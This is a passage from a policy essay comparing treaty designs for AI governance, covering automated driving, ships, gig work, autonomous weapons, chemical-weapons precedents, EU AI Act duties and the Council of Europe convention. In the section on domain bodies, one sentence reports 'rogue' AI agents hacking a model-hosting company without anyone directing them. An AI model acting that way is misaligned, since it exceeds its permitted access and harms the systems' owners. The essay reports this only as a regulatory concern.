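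Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's analysis of the draft, contrasts this approach with a single performance limit. A limit on deaths per mile would be simpler, but deaths are too rare for a manufacturer to prove much by driving. American roads see roughly one death per 100 million miles, or p = 10⁻⁸ per mile. At that rate, the chance of driving n miles without a death is about

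e^(−np),

which falls to 5% when np ≈ 3, so n ≈ 3 / 10⁻⁸ = 300 million miles. A company would need about 300 million miles without a death to be 95% confident that its system was no worse than average. After a major software update it might have to start again.

Somebody has to judge a safety case, and two authorities can read the same evidence and disagree about whether the remaining risk is unreasonable. Under the 1958 agreement, approval from the more lenient authority can open other countries' markets to the vehicle. The International Automobile Federation's *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026) welcomed the rules but called them the beginning of a framework that will need refinement, not a final validation of the technology.

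Still, driving suits use-based rules about as well as any use does. A driving system performs one task, people have done that task for over a century, and every country already has an authority that deals with cars. Even so, the draft took roughly ten years to finish, according to Sidley. The rules also leave out systems that only assist a human driver, which the forum covers in a separate regulation.

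### Ships and platform work

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, began with a voluntary code. According to IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships* (2026), the code covers cargo ships and aims for the level of safety expected of a conventional ship. NUS Centre for International Law's *A new International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships* analyzed an advanced draft and found that it covered both remotely operated and autonomous ships, even those with a crew on board. PortCalls' *IMO adopts safety code for autonomous ships as AI tech advances* (2026) reported that the master keeps overall responsibility but does not have to be on the ship.

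Cyprus Mail's *IMO sets course for autonomous ships with first global safety code* (2026) reports that the IMO aims to adopt a mandatory version of the code by 1 July 2030 and bring it into force on 1 January 2032. It plans to gather experience with the voluntary code first. This seems sensible while few autonomous ships are at sea, but it leaves five and a half years without binding rules written for them. They must still comply with the existing convention on safety at sea, which makes the gap less worrying.

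The International Labour Organization (ILO), where governments negotiate alongside employers and unions, went straight to a treaty. Convention 193 covers people who find work through digital platforms, such as delivery riders. Human Rights Watch's *ILO adopts landmark treaty on gig work* (2026) calls it the first global treaty to set binding labour standards for gig work. The convention also covers algorithmic management, the use of software to do a manager's work, such as assigning jobs or suspending accounts. Eurofound's *Adoption of ILO Convention No. 193* (2026) notes that it applies to self-employed workers as well as employees, so a platform cannot avoid it by calling its riders independent contractors.

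States must now decide whether to ratify, according to *ILO adopts global standard on platform work* (2026) by the law firm alliance Ius Laboris. ILO conventions normally take effect twelve months after the second ratification, so this one could not bind any state before June 2027. No member has to ratify, but the ILO's constitution requires every member to put a new convention before its parliament or another competent authority, usually within a year, even if its government voted against it.

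The convention's scope depends on the type of work. If a delivery platform and an ordinary warehouse use the same program to schedule shifts, the convention will protect the riders but not the warehouse staff.

### Autonomous weapons

The 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons is a framework with separate protocols on particular weapons. One protocol, from 1995, prohibited lasers designed to blind people, before any army had used such lasers widely. Many states want another protocol on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS). The convention's 128 parties have discussed these systems for more than ten years, recently in a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE).

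The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (December 2025) describes a lethal autonomous weapons system as a combination of weapons and technology that can identify, select and engage a target without a human operator intervening in those tasks. A drone that circles over an area, recognises an enemy radar and dives onto it would qualify, even if a soldier had programmed it in advance to look for radars. A missile that a soldier aims at one particular radar would not, because the soldier selects the target.

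During the final negotiations in September 2026, some states proposed definitions based on a system's purpose or primary function, but the group did not adopt them. According to a United Nations transcript, the chair put on record that what matters is "what a system is capable of doing". A state therefore cannot exclude its drone from the definition by calling it a surveillance aircraft. EU law gives much more weight to a system's declared purpose, but outsiders can check a company's sales documents, whereas an army has strong reasons to keep its plans secret.

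The main idea for regulating these weapons is a two-tier approach, which Switzerland described in a September session as "clear prohibitions of certain systems and effective regulations of others" (United Nations, *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies*, 2026).

The December draft prohibits weapons that are inherently indiscriminate or cause unnecessary suffering, weapons whose effects the user cannot anticipate and limit as the law requires, and attacks on civilians. For all other systems, states should ensure human judgement and control suited to the situation, and limit the types of target, the area, the duration and the number of attacks a system can make on its own. Somebody must be able to deactivate the system in time, or it must be able to disable itself, and it should not be able to change its mission significantly without a human.

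Nearly all the prohibitions in the draft repeat international humanitarian law, the law that governs the conduct of war. For example, it is already illegal to attack civilians with any weapon. The limits on area and duration are more specific than existing law, but the draft words them with "should", which makes them recommendations rather than requirements. A protocol that copied the draft would therefore add few binding rules to existing law.

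The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) wants a treaty to go further by banning autonomous weapons that target people directly and limiting the rest to targets that are military objects by nature, such as tanks. Under that rule, the drone could attack radars but not soldiers, even though soldiers are lawful targets in war.

The states most in favour of a treaty argue that the laws of war did not anticipate machines choosing targets. According to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Austria told a preparatory meeting that without common rules, countries would develop a "myriad" of national approaches and interpretations. Austria also doubted that another round of discussion without a mandate to negotiate would settle anything.

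Russia told the same meeting that humanitarian law already applies in full and that it saw no convincing argument for further restrictions. It expects autonomous weapons to reduce some of the harm of war, and wants each state to choose its own form of human control. Turkey joined the September consensus on the understanding that the text created no new obligations, and opposed using it as a step towards a binding treaty. The United States favoured voluntary norms, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). China's position was less definite. It supported developing rules within the convention and asked for a mandate that everyone could accept.

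Russia's point about existing law is strong against a treaty that only repeats that law, but much weaker against one that sets numerical or geographical limits. Two armies could both accept that an attack must be proportionate and still disagree about whether a drone may search for targets over a town for six hours, and a treaty could settle that disagreement. Whether autonomous weapons would spare civilians is an empirical question, and a state that expects them to do so could still accept tight limits on their use in settings where they would not.

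The group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September, after cuts to the text. The chair removed a paragraph on making and acquiring illegal systems because some delegations thought "shall" sounded too much like a treaty, while "should" might have weakened existing obligations. Some states regretted the removal, and Austria complained afterwards that a few delegations had brought fundamental changes at the last minute. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) also found the report weaker than the progress in the talks, but thought it a sufficient basis for negotiations.

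Seven states, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, proposed to begin those negotiations at the convention's review conference in November. In August, the campaign group Stop Killer Robots (2026) had counted 66 parties ready to negotiate on the basis of the draft, just over half of the membership. By November, its broader count of states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one had reached 98, according to JURIST. But the convention works by consensus, so any party can block a decision. The conference ended on 21 November with a mandate to "elaborate" an instrument in 2027 and 2028 and to decide later whether it will be binding.

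The conference's Swiss president called this a significant step forward. Beatrice Fihn, who leads the advocacy organization Lex International, told the Associated Press that it was "pushing the can down the road for two more years" (ABC News, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, 2026). Both descriptions are fair. The group's mandate was to formulate elements of an instrument and is now to draft the instrument itself, but the states that oppose a binding text have made no concessions.

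Negotiations on driving succeeded and those on weapons did not partly because common vehicle rules help each country's manufacturers sell abroad, whereas a weapons treaty restricts each country's own army and helps that country only if rivals comply. The consensus rule does not fully explain the difference, since the parties to the 1998 vehicle agreement also adopt global regulations by consensus. States could negotiate a weapons treaty elsewhere by majority vote, as they did for landmines and cluster munitions, but the United States and Russia stayed out of both treaties.

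Any of these texts would also leave much military AI unregulated. A program that recommends targets to an officer who approves each strike is outside the definition, even if the officer approves a hundred strikes an hour. The Dutch government hosted a summit in 2023 that produced a call to action on military AI in general, but the call was a political text without binding limits.

### When the use is hard to pin down

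Suppose the developer of the model used in the triage tool also offers that model as a chatbot. The developer states in its terms that the chatbot does not give medical advice, but people describe their chest pains to it anyway. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health in January 2026, it let users connect their medical records but said the product was not meant for diagnosis or treatment.

Under a rule based on intended use, a chatbot with such a disclaimer is probably not a medical device. The disclaimer would not protect a developer whose advertising promised diagnoses, because EU law counts advertising as evidence of purpose. But a developer that markets its product carefully can serve millions of patients without a medical regulator examining it. The AI Act requires developers to plan for foreseeable misuse, but this does not close the gap because it applies only to systems that are already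 high-risk.

A rule based on actual use would cover the chatbot, but it might cover far too much. People ask general-purpose models about medicine, law, tax and electrical wiring, and a developer that needed approval for each subject would have a strong incentive to make its model refuse to answer. That could leave someone with chest pains and no doctor nearby worse off. A treaty could instead require developers to measure how people use their products and to test any use that is both common and dangerous. The developer would then need good evidence that the chatbot tells people with heart attack symptoms to go to hospital, but would not need full approval for it as a medical device.

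The gap is smaller when an organisation uses the model to serve patients. If a hospital adopted the ordinary chatbot for triage, it would become the provider of a high-risk system under the AI Act, because it had changed the chatbot's purpose. The hospital would have all the provider's duties, possibly without the technical information needed to fulfil them.

An agent, an AI system that carries out tasks with little supervision, raises a different difficulty because it can have several uses at once. Suppose the hospital has one agent that ranks patients, schedules nurses and orders supplies. Medical rules apply to the ranking and employment rules may apply to the schedules, while ordering bandages needs no special rule. If each regulator examines only its own part, nobody examines how the parts affect each other. The agent might rank patients well and write lawful schedules, yet move the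 only experienced nurse out of the emergency department on a Saturday night to avoid paying overtime.

Applying the strictest rule to everything the agent does would catch this, but the hospital would then need medical-grade evidence even for ordering bandages. The regulators could instead appoint one among them to assess the agent as a whole. Either way, approval does little good if the agent can take on new kinds of work the next day. The weapons draft limits systems that change their own missions. A treaty could similarly require human authorisation, and perhaps a new assessment, before an agent moves into another regulated domain.

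### The reach of domain bodies

Supporters of domain bodies can point to the expertise and institutions these bodies already have. The vehicle forum has expertise in testing brakes and now driving software, and national approval authorities apply its regulations. Shipping has inspectors in ports, and employers and unions take part when the ILO drafts standards. States have already joined the underlying treaties, so a new vehicle regulation does not need new ratifications. A new general AI body would have to build all of this and would probably hire many of the same experts.

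Domain bodies also know what level of risk is acceptable in their field. The IMO could ask for the same level of safety as on conventional ships because it has long experience with them. The experts who tried to agree on a risk limit for frontier models had no comparable starting point.

The main objection is that no domain body is responsible for risks that arise when a developer trains a model. The model beneath the triage tool is skilled at cyberattacks before anybody has chosen a use for it. A medical regulator could test the tool thoroughly without looking for that skill, because it has nothing to do with ranking patients. The vehicle forum and the IMO would have no reason to look for it either, even if the same model were in cars and ships.

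Harm always occurs in some setting, and breaking into a hospital's network is already a crime, but criminals do not submit their intended use for approval. In some recent cases, there was apparently no intended use at all. Uuk relays a warning from Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, that incidents such as the hacking of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, by "rogue" OpenAI agents are likely to recur. If nobody chose to use the agents for hacking, a rule governing that use would not have restrained anyone.

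A domain body could ask a medical software firm for evidence about the model inside its product. But the firm did not train the model and may know little more about it than the regulator does. The model's developer has that knowledge, but it can decline to answer because it sells a general-purpose model, not a medical device.

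## Combining capability and use in one treaty

Rules on use and rules on capability each deal with only one of the two dangers in the triage example. A treaty can contain both kinds of rule, but its drafters then have to settle what happens in every combination of capability and use. The combinations form a grid, and a small one for the triage example might look like this:

| Model | Used to order bandages | Used to rank emergency patients | Used to attack a network |
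|---|---|---|---|
| Below the capability threshold | No special duties | The software firm shows that the ranking is safe, and the hospital keeps a nurse in charge | The attacker is guilty of a crime |
| Above the capability threshold | The developer tests and secures the model | The developer tests and secures the model, and the firm and the hospital do as above | The developer must try to prevent such attacks, and the attacker is guilty of a crime |

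A developer's duties depend mainly on how capable its model is, and everyone else's depend mainly on how they use it, so a treaty can mostly add the two sets of duties together. For example, a hospital that uses a very powerful model to order bandages has no extra duties, because testing the model is the developer's job.

A treaty can combine duties only if people can perform all of them at once. Suppose the developer discovers that its model helps attackers, and the capability rule requires a fix within days. The medical rule requires the software firm to retest the triage tool before running it on a changed model, and retesting takes months. The treaty could make the developer withdraw the old model from the public at once but let approved medical tools keep using it for a fixed period. That should be safe enough, since an attacker can do little with a model that only ranks patients. A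 clause that made the stricter rule prevail would not resolve the conflict, because both rules are strict.

Drafters also have to consider existing treaties. Under the Vienna Convention, if two treaties on the same subject conflict, the later one normally prevails between states that are party to both. A new AI treaty might therefore accidentally weaken the UN rules on automated driving. To prevent this kind of problem, the *Chemical Weapons Convention* (1993) includes a clause preserving the duties that states had already accepted under the 1925 ban on using poison gas and the 1972 convention on biological weapons.

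### A precedent from chemical weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention is also the closest working precedent for the grid as a whole, because industry needs many of the chemicals that can kill people. Its main ban, on ever developing, making, keeping or using chemical weapons, depends on purpose. Any toxic chemical, or ingredient for one, counts as a weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted purpose and holds a type and quantity that fit that purpose.

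The permitted purposes are peaceful ones such as industry, farming, research and medicine; protection against chemical weapons; military uses that do not rely on toxicity; and law enforcement, including riot control. A laboratory could therefore make a few grams of nerve agent to test gas masks, but it would have difficulty justifying half a tonne for that purpose.

Three lists, called schedules, determine which chemicals governments must declare and inspectors may check. Schedule 1 covers chemicals with a high potential for use as weapons and little or no peaceful use. Schedule 2 covers chemicals that pose a significant risk but that industry does not make in large commercial quantities. Schedule 3 covers those that industry may make in such quantities. Another rule covers big plants that make unlisted organic chemicals.

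| Chemicals | Example | Declare above | Inspect above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Sarin, mustard gas | Any amount, except in laboratories making under 100 g a year for research or medicine | Every declared facility |
| Schedule 2, one specially marked agent | BZ, which incapacitates people | 1 kg | 10 kg |
| Schedule 2, other toxic chemicals | Amiton | 100 kg | 1 tonne |
| Schedule 2, ingredients | Thiodiglycol | 1 tonne | 10 tonnes |
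| Schedule 3 | Phosgene, hydrogen cyanide | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes |
| Unlisted organic chemicals | Many industrial products | 200 tonnes, or 30 if they contain phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine | 200 tonnes |

These amounts are for one plant or site over a year. Under Schedule 1, a state also may not hold more than one tonne in total at any time or acquire more than one tonne in a year.

Phosgene was used as a choking gas in the First World War and is now used to make plastics. A government need not declare a factory that makes 20 tonnes a year, but it must declare one that makes 50 tonnes, and inspectors may visit one that makes 250 tonnes. All of this production is legal, but filling even one shell with phosgene to poison soldiers is illegal, in any amount.

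The ban on chemical weapons also covers chemicals that are not in the schedules. The nerve agents known as Novichoks joined Schedule 1 in June 2020, two years after somebody used one in the English city of Salisbury, but making them as weapons was already illegal. An AI treaty could similarly ban using any model for certain purposes, such as attacking hospitals, and separately list the kinds of model that developers must declare and test.

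A ban on purposes is hard to check without such lists and inspections. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) cites the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no formal inspection process. The Soviet Union developed biological weapons in secret until defectors exposed the program. Inspections do not guarantee compliance, since Syria used chemical weapons despite inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention. Inspections are also rare. According to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023), only two major agreements outside nuclear arms control have required verification since the Second World War. They are the Chemical Weapons Convention and a treaty on conventional forces in Europe, which states have abandoned.

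AI differs from chemicals in several ways that weaken the comparison, and the most serious is commercial. The chemicals in Schedule 1, which are the most tightly controlled, have almost no peaceful use, so industry lost little when states restricted them. AI models tend to become more dangerous as they become more useful, because better programming skills make them both more capable of cyberattacks and more valuable to customers. An AI equivalent of Schedule 1 would therefore include the industry's best products.

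Limits on quantity would also work less well for AI models than for chemicals. A tonne of sarin is far more dangerous than a kilogram, and making that much requires a plant that inspectors can find. Anyone with one copy of a model can easily make a thousand more, so a limit on copies would do little. Chips are a closer equivalent to tonnes of sarin because they are physical and scarce, but they are only an input. Chemicals also keep their properties, whereas a developer can make a model more capable with extra training or better tools after the authorities have classified it.

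Purpose is also harder to apply as a test for AI than for chemicals. A batch of phosgene is used either to make plastic or to fill a shell, but one AI model can rank patients for a nurse and look for software flaws for an attacker at the same time. Its developer can truthfully declare a peaceful purpose while others misuse it. A purpose-based ban for AI would therefore have to apply mainly to users, and developers would have a separate duty to look for misuse and try to prevent it.

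### How EU law connects the developer, the software firm and the hospital

The EU already applies both kinds of rule to the same product. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) explains that an agent built on another company's general-purpose model creates "two distinct regulatory objects". The model's developer has duties for the model, the company that builds the agent has duties for the system if its use is high-risk, and the deployer has separate duties. In the triage example, these three parties would be the model's developer, the software firm and the hospital.

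The software firm cannot do its part without help. To show that the ranking is safe, it may need to know what kind of text the model learned from, how well it handles medical abbreviations, and when the developer plans to replace it. Since August 2025, the AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models to give companies that build on them a set of documents. These cover:

- the tasks the model should perform and the developer's policy on acceptable use;
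- its design, number of parameters, inputs and outputs;
- the type and origin of its training data;
- the technical means of building it into a product.

Open-source models are exempt unless they pose systemic risk.

The Act also requires the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers to specify in a written agreement the information, capabilities and technical access that the provider needs (European Commission, *Article 25*). *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, explains that this should let the provider comply fully even though it relies on other companies' components.

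In April 2026, MLex's *EU lawmakers set to agree on tighter value chain duties* reported a provisional deal to extend these duties to developers of general-purpose models and make breaches punishable. The amended article now expressly names AI models. The amendments took effect on 27 July, according to *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, a briefing by the law firm White & Case. But companies will not need the written agreement for listed uses until December 2027, because it is one of the high-risk requirements.

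Even then, what a firm learns will depend largely on bargaining. A small medical firm has little power over a developer with millions of customers, so the "necessary" information may be whatever the developer usually provides. The required documents also do not expressly include the results of tests for dangerous abilities, which the developer records for the authorities. Withholding these results from customers makes sense, because a detailed account of how a model breaks into networks would help attackers. But the software firm may need a warning if somebody could use its tool to attack the hospital.

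Another gap arises when a hospital turns an ordinary chatbot into a triage tool and so becomes the provider of a high-risk system. The chatbot's original provider must normally cooperate and hand over information, but it is exempt if it clearly stated that nobody may turn the chatbot into a high-risk system, which a cautious provider has good reason to do.

Within the EU, one law can bind all the companies involved. But in the triage example the companies are in different countries, so the developer may have no duty to answer a foreign firm's questions. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* reports an argument that a developer can sell one model everywhere but give full documentation only to European customers, because a second set of documents costs little compared with training. It also reports the counterargument that the safety measures in the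 EU's code of practice for developers apply to the model itself, so customers everywhere get them. These views are compatible, because safety measures may spread from one large market to the rest without a treaty even if documentation does not. A treaty could therefore add a good deal just by extending the duty to inform.

### Three designs for a treaty

Published proposals combine capability and use in quite different ways. Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues (2024), in *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, a paper for the Canadian think tank CIGI, suggest a framework convention and an early protocol on global public safety. They want this protocol early because the harms could be catastrophic and could arrive within a few years. It would sort AI systems into four tiers:

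- Negligible risk: no common restrictions, though states may make their own.
- Manageable risk: everyone who develops or uses the system needs a licence that meets common standards.
- Tolerable risk: only an international joint laboratory may develop or run the system.
- Unacceptable risk: nobody may develop the system until adequate safety measures exist.

(Confusingly, a "tolerable" risk is higher than a "manageable" one.)

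States would decide politically how much risk to tolerate, perhaps by comparison with nuclear plants, where the chance of severe core damage must typically be below one in 10,000 per year. Scientists would estimate the risk of each system, and regulators would use the most cautious estimates if the scientists disagreed. This division of labour is sensible, but it relies on methods that Cass-Beggs and colleagues admit are still at an early stage.

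The tiers measure only global risks, so ranking patients badly would not move the triage tool out of the lowest tier. But the model it runs on could be in a higher tier. If that model posed a "manageable" risk, the hospital would apparently need a licence, because the rule covers users as well as developers. If a later version moved up to "tolerable", only the joint laboratory could run it, so the hospital could not use it even for a harmless task. Separate protocols could cover other subjects, such as military AI.

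Stauffacher (2026), in *Sovereignty, Access, and Extreme Risks*, a July paper for the Geneva foundation ICT4Peace, proposes making much less of the system binding. Binding rules would cover only loss of human control over the most advanced systems and the misuse of advanced AI for biological, cyber or military harm. States and developers would cooperate voluntarily on test methods, incident reports and documentation. Each state would keep full control of everything else, including the rules on deployment.

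The core would apply to models trained with at least 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ FLOP that also show capability well beyond the previous state of the art. If a model must meet both conditions, the core would exclude the 400-billion-parameter model from the earlier example, however good it was at cyberattacks, because its training took only 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. It might also exclude a company whose model only matched the state of the art.

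Stauffacher uses banking as a precedent. After the 2008 financial crisis, governments agreed on extra capital requirements and tighter supervision for banks whose failure would endanger the global system, and left most other banking rules to each country. Regulators identify these banks by their size and by judgements about, for example, how closely they are connected to others. This is a good model for choosing which companies to cover, but a weaker precedent for a binding treaty, because the Basel Committee, which developed the standards, has no power to make law and relies on its members to adopt them.

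Ullah and Sohail (2025), in *Regulating AI Across Borders*, argue for a broader treaty. All states would have general obligations, and annexes would add rules for biometric surveillance, autonomous weapons and algorithmic decisions in criminal justice. Developers of general-purpose AI would have to assess risks before release, undergo audits afterwards and keep disclosing their systems' effects. Ullah and Sohail cite the Biological Weapons Convention as a model for the annexes, but that convention has no annexes. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which has them, would be a better example.

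Ullah and Sohail's tiers classify states, not AI systems. As under the Paris Agreement on climate change, countries with less money and expertise would accept lighter commitments. This could bring in many states that would otherwise stay out. But it could also encourage developers to move to countries with lighter duties, which is one of the problems Ullah and Sohail want to solve. A treaty could avoid this by giving all developers the same duties and letting poorer states use outside help to supervise those developers.

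| Proposal | Rules based on capability or risk | Rules based on use | Effect on the triage tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cass-Beggs and colleagues | Four tiers of global risk | Possible separate protocols | Licence needed if the model poses a manageable risk |
| Stauffacher | Binding core above a high threshold | None binding | National rules |
| Ullah and Sohail | Assessments, audits and disclosures for general-purpose AI | Annexes for three sensitive areas | General duties, but no medical annex |

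All three would leave the details of how a tool should rank patients to national law or to bodies that already deal with medical devices.

### Should the binding part be narrow?

The argument for a narrow binding core has four premises:

1. Some harms from AI cross borders.
2. These harms come mainly from highly capable systems.
3. States can identify the level of capability at which the danger begins.
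4. States accept narrow duties more readily than broad ones.

If these claims are true, states should begin with binding rules for the most capable systems and leave the rest to voluntary cooperation and national law.

Some harms from AI cross borders, but that alone does not mean states need a treaty. A country can limit the damage from attacks by making its hospitals' networks more secure, and one with a large market can set conditions for any developer that wants to sell there. However, an attacker does not need to be a customer in the country under attack, and that country may have no influence over which models a foreign developer releases.

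Covering every harm that crosses borders would also make the treaty's core too broad. In an example from *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, a developer's training data and safety measures determine whether a model can produce sexual images of children, but people can then produce them wherever the model is available. Stauffacher limits the core to cross-border harms that are also potentially catastrophic. That may be a reasonable place to start, but states could disagree about which harms are severe enough to qualify.

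It is less clear that the harms come mainly from highly capable systems. Criminals can do a lot of damage with ordinary models, and a small specialised model might help somebody design a pathogen. Stauffacher acknowledges that capable models are also spreading to smaller devices, away from the large data centres that are easiest to oversee. Supporters of a narrow core can reply that new dangerous abilities usually appear first in frontier models, so rules for those models give everyone else time to prepare. How much time is uncertain, because on the estimates in the section on capability, the compute needed for a given ability could fall tenfold in seven months to two years. That might be enough time to fix known flaws in a hospital's software, but probably not to replace its old equipment.

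Nobody has yet identified the level at which the danger begins, although the signatories of the Seoul statement, reproduced in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), hoped to have proposals ready before the Paris summit. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) found that definitions of intolerable risk were still largely qualitative or based on capabilities. Scher and colleagues warn that the numerical limits in their draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), should be treated "only as guesses".

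A limit can be useful without being exact. Phosgene does not become more dangerous when a factory's output rises from 199 tonnes to 201, but inspectors need a limit somewhere. Arbitrary limits are acceptable in the chemical convention because its general ban still applies below them, and a narrow AI core would need something similar. Cass-Beggs and colleagues suggest a suitable duty, under which no state may allow the development or use of a system that poses an unacceptable risk to global public safety unless the international community authorises it. Adding this duty to Stauffacher's core would make an error in the compute threshold much less serious, although states would still have to agree on what "unacceptable" means.

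The premise about what states will accept is the most doubtful. A narrow core would place little burden on most countries because they have no frontier developers, but it would restrict the United States and China, whose consent matters most. The analyst Anton Leicht, cited in the mapping, argues that international instruments cannot bind a US government that treats control over its AI industry as a strategic imperative. Even a narrow treaty can fail over inspections. Wasil and colleagues note that the United States rejected a proposal for verifying compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention because it was concerned about companies' proprietary information.

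Stauffacher replies that rivals can negotiate over rules that depend on what a system can do, because the same rules would apply to American, Chinese, European and open models. Each country would accept limits in exchange for limits on its rivals. The United States and Russia joined the Chemical Weapons Convention despite having the world's largest declared stockpiles. But by then chemical weapons had lost much of their military value to both countries, whereas the United States and China see frontier AI as a source of future power.

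Other countries would also need a reason to join. Stauffacher thinks most would reject a binding core that seemed to protect the countries already ahead in AI, so he wants to combine it with funding, shared regional computing centres and help in adapting open models. The precedent is the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which paired limits on weapons with a promise to share peaceful technology. Many developing countries think the nuclear powers did not keep that promise, so they may want the money and computing access before they ratify. Even a treaty with only a few restrictions could therefore require long negotiations over who pays for this assistance.

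## The Council of Europe convention, which leaves the grading to each state

The three proposals in the previous section would put their tiers, thresholds or lists of uses in the treaty itself. A treaty can instead give all parties one general duty and let each decide how strict to be with each kind of system. The Council of Europe's *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the only AI treaty open for signature, takes this approach. The Council of Europe, an organisation of 46 states that promotes human rights and is separate from the EU, opened it for signature in September 2024.

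### A duty that each party grades for itself

Article 1(2) requires each party to "adopt or maintain" measures that give effect to the convention. The measures must be "graduated and differentiated" according to the severity and probability of harm to human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A party should therefore be stricter about software that helps to decide asylum claims than about software that recommends films. The convention does not specify how much stricter, and it does not list high-risk uses.

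The treaty's explanatory report (Council of Europe, 2024) is a guide to the text but not an authoritative interpretation of it. According to the report, each party decides how to balance the competing interests in each field. A party may rely on existing laws, such as those on data protection or discrimination. It may also rely on administrative measures, non-binding guidance and court decisions.

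Article 16 contains the most specific duties. Each party must have measures to identify, assess, prevent and reduce the risks of AI systems. These measures must:

- take account of a system's context and intended use, and of how severe and probable its effects could be;
- consider, where appropriate, the views of people whose rights the system may affect;
- continue throughout the system's life, with monitoring and written records;
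- require tests, where appropriate, before first use and after significant changes.

Under Article 16(4), each party must also assess whether it needs a moratorium or ban on uses that it considers incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law, but it need not impose one. For example, the EU bans most emotion recognition in workplaces, but another party could examine the same software, decide that a warning to employees is enough, and still comply.

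The convention sets no threshold for training compute or tested capability. It defines an AI system as any machine-based system that infers from its inputs how to produce outputs such as predictions or decisions, so the definition covers both a frontier model and a small program that predicts missed appointments. A model's capability matters only if a party thinks it makes harm to human rights more severe or more likely.

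The negotiators started with something closer to fixed tiers. Stoyanova (2025) traces how the text changed in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. The first draft, from June 2022, had separate rules for "significant" risks, unacceptable risks that states would ban only if nothing else could reduce them, and unacceptable risks that they would ban outright. The next draft, from January 2023, no longer had these levels. The negotiations were confidential, so Stoyanova could not document the reasons. A draft from July 2023 dropped the direct regulation of private companies and several specific rights, including a right to human review.

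### HUDERIA, a voluntary way to assess risk

The Council of Europe also offers a method for judging how serious a system's risks are. It is called HUDERIA, a loose acronym for an assessment based on human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and both public bodies and companies can use it. The Council of Europe's *HUDERIA Methodology and Model* (2026) divides the work into four parts:

1. Risk analysis: a team describes the system's purpose, design and setting, and lists the harms it might cause.
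2. Stakeholder engagement: the team consults people whom the system may affect.
3. Impact assessment: the team examines each harm in more detail.
4. Mitigation: the team plans how to prevent, reduce or remedy the harms.

The team judges each harm by its scale (how serious it is), its scope (how many people it affects and for how long), its reversibility and its probability. After the first part, the team can stop if the risks are insignificant. It should also ask whether the system is worth building, or whether existing methods would solve the problem better.

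Suppose a hospital used HUDERIA to assess the triage tool. It sees 50,000 emergency patients a year, of whom 1% need treatment within minutes. The tool ranks 2% of these urgent patients too low, and nurses catch four out of five of its mistakes. The number of urgent patients who wait too long because of the tool is then

50,000 × 0.01 × 0.02 × 0.2 = 2 per year.

The scale is very high because these patients may die, and death is irreversible. The scope is small if the hospital counts only the patients who come to harm. The probability that the tool affects a given patient is one in 25,000, but the probability that it affects at least one patient during the year is about 86% (1 − e⁻²). HUDERIA has no fixed formula for combining the four variables, so one hospital could honestly call this risk low and another could call it severe. A government that wanted consistent answers would have to supply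 its own definitions. A fair assessment would also compare the tool with nurses working alone, because HUDERIA is meant to assess how much risk the AI adds.

HUDERIA has no legal force, and the Council of Europe does not intend it as an aid to interpreting the convention. Parties may use all of it, part of it or a different method, as long as they meet their duties under Article 16. The Council of Europe's Committee of Ministers approved the general method in February 2025 and detailed material for the risk analysis in February 2026. The material on stakeholder engagement was still unfinished when the combined edition came out in April 2026.

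The method suits the triage tool better than the general-purpose model it runs on. A team can describe where the tool will operate and whom it may harm, but the model can be used in too many settings to list. HUDERIA includes questions about misuse beyond a system's intended purpose, so the model's developer could consider cyberattacks, but it would still have to decide for itself how much skill at attacking networks makes the risk significant.

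### Each party's choice about private companies

Each party must apply the convention to AI activities by public authorities and by private actors working on their behalf. For all other private actors, Article 3 requires a party to "address risks and impacts", either by applying the convention's principles and obligations to those actors or by taking "other appropriate measures". According to the Council of Europe's explanatory report, these measures may be administrative or even voluntary, and a party does not necessarily need new legislation.

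Each party must declare its choice when it signs or ratifies, and can change it at any time. The Dutch Treaty Database contains three such declarations. The last column of the table shows what each would mean for a triage tool in a private hospital.

| Declaration | Date | Approach to private actors | Rules for the triage tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | 15 May 2026 | Applies the obligations through the AI Act; other EU laws may contribute | The Act's high-risk rules, once they start, and medical device law |
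| Norway | 5 September 2024 | Applies the obligations to private actors | The convention's full obligations, through laws that Norway chooses |
| Ukraine | 15 May 2025 | Takes "other appropriate measures", which it does not specify | Whatever measures Ukraine chooses |

Stoyanova finds it hard to distinguish the two options, because a party has wide discretion under either. The choice probably still matters for accountability. Other governments can compare Norwegian law with the convention's list of obligations, but Ukraine's declaration gives them little to compare Ukrainian law with.

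The EU's declaration is the most specific, but it relies on a law that the EU can amend on its own. About ten weeks after the EU ratified the convention, amendments to the AI Act took effect, postponing the rules for high-risk systems. If the convention entered into force in mid-2027, the EU would be a party several months before its main rules for triage tools applied.

### What the convention excludes

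National defence is entirely outside the convention. An army's autonomous drone is therefore excluded, however capable it is and whatever its targets.

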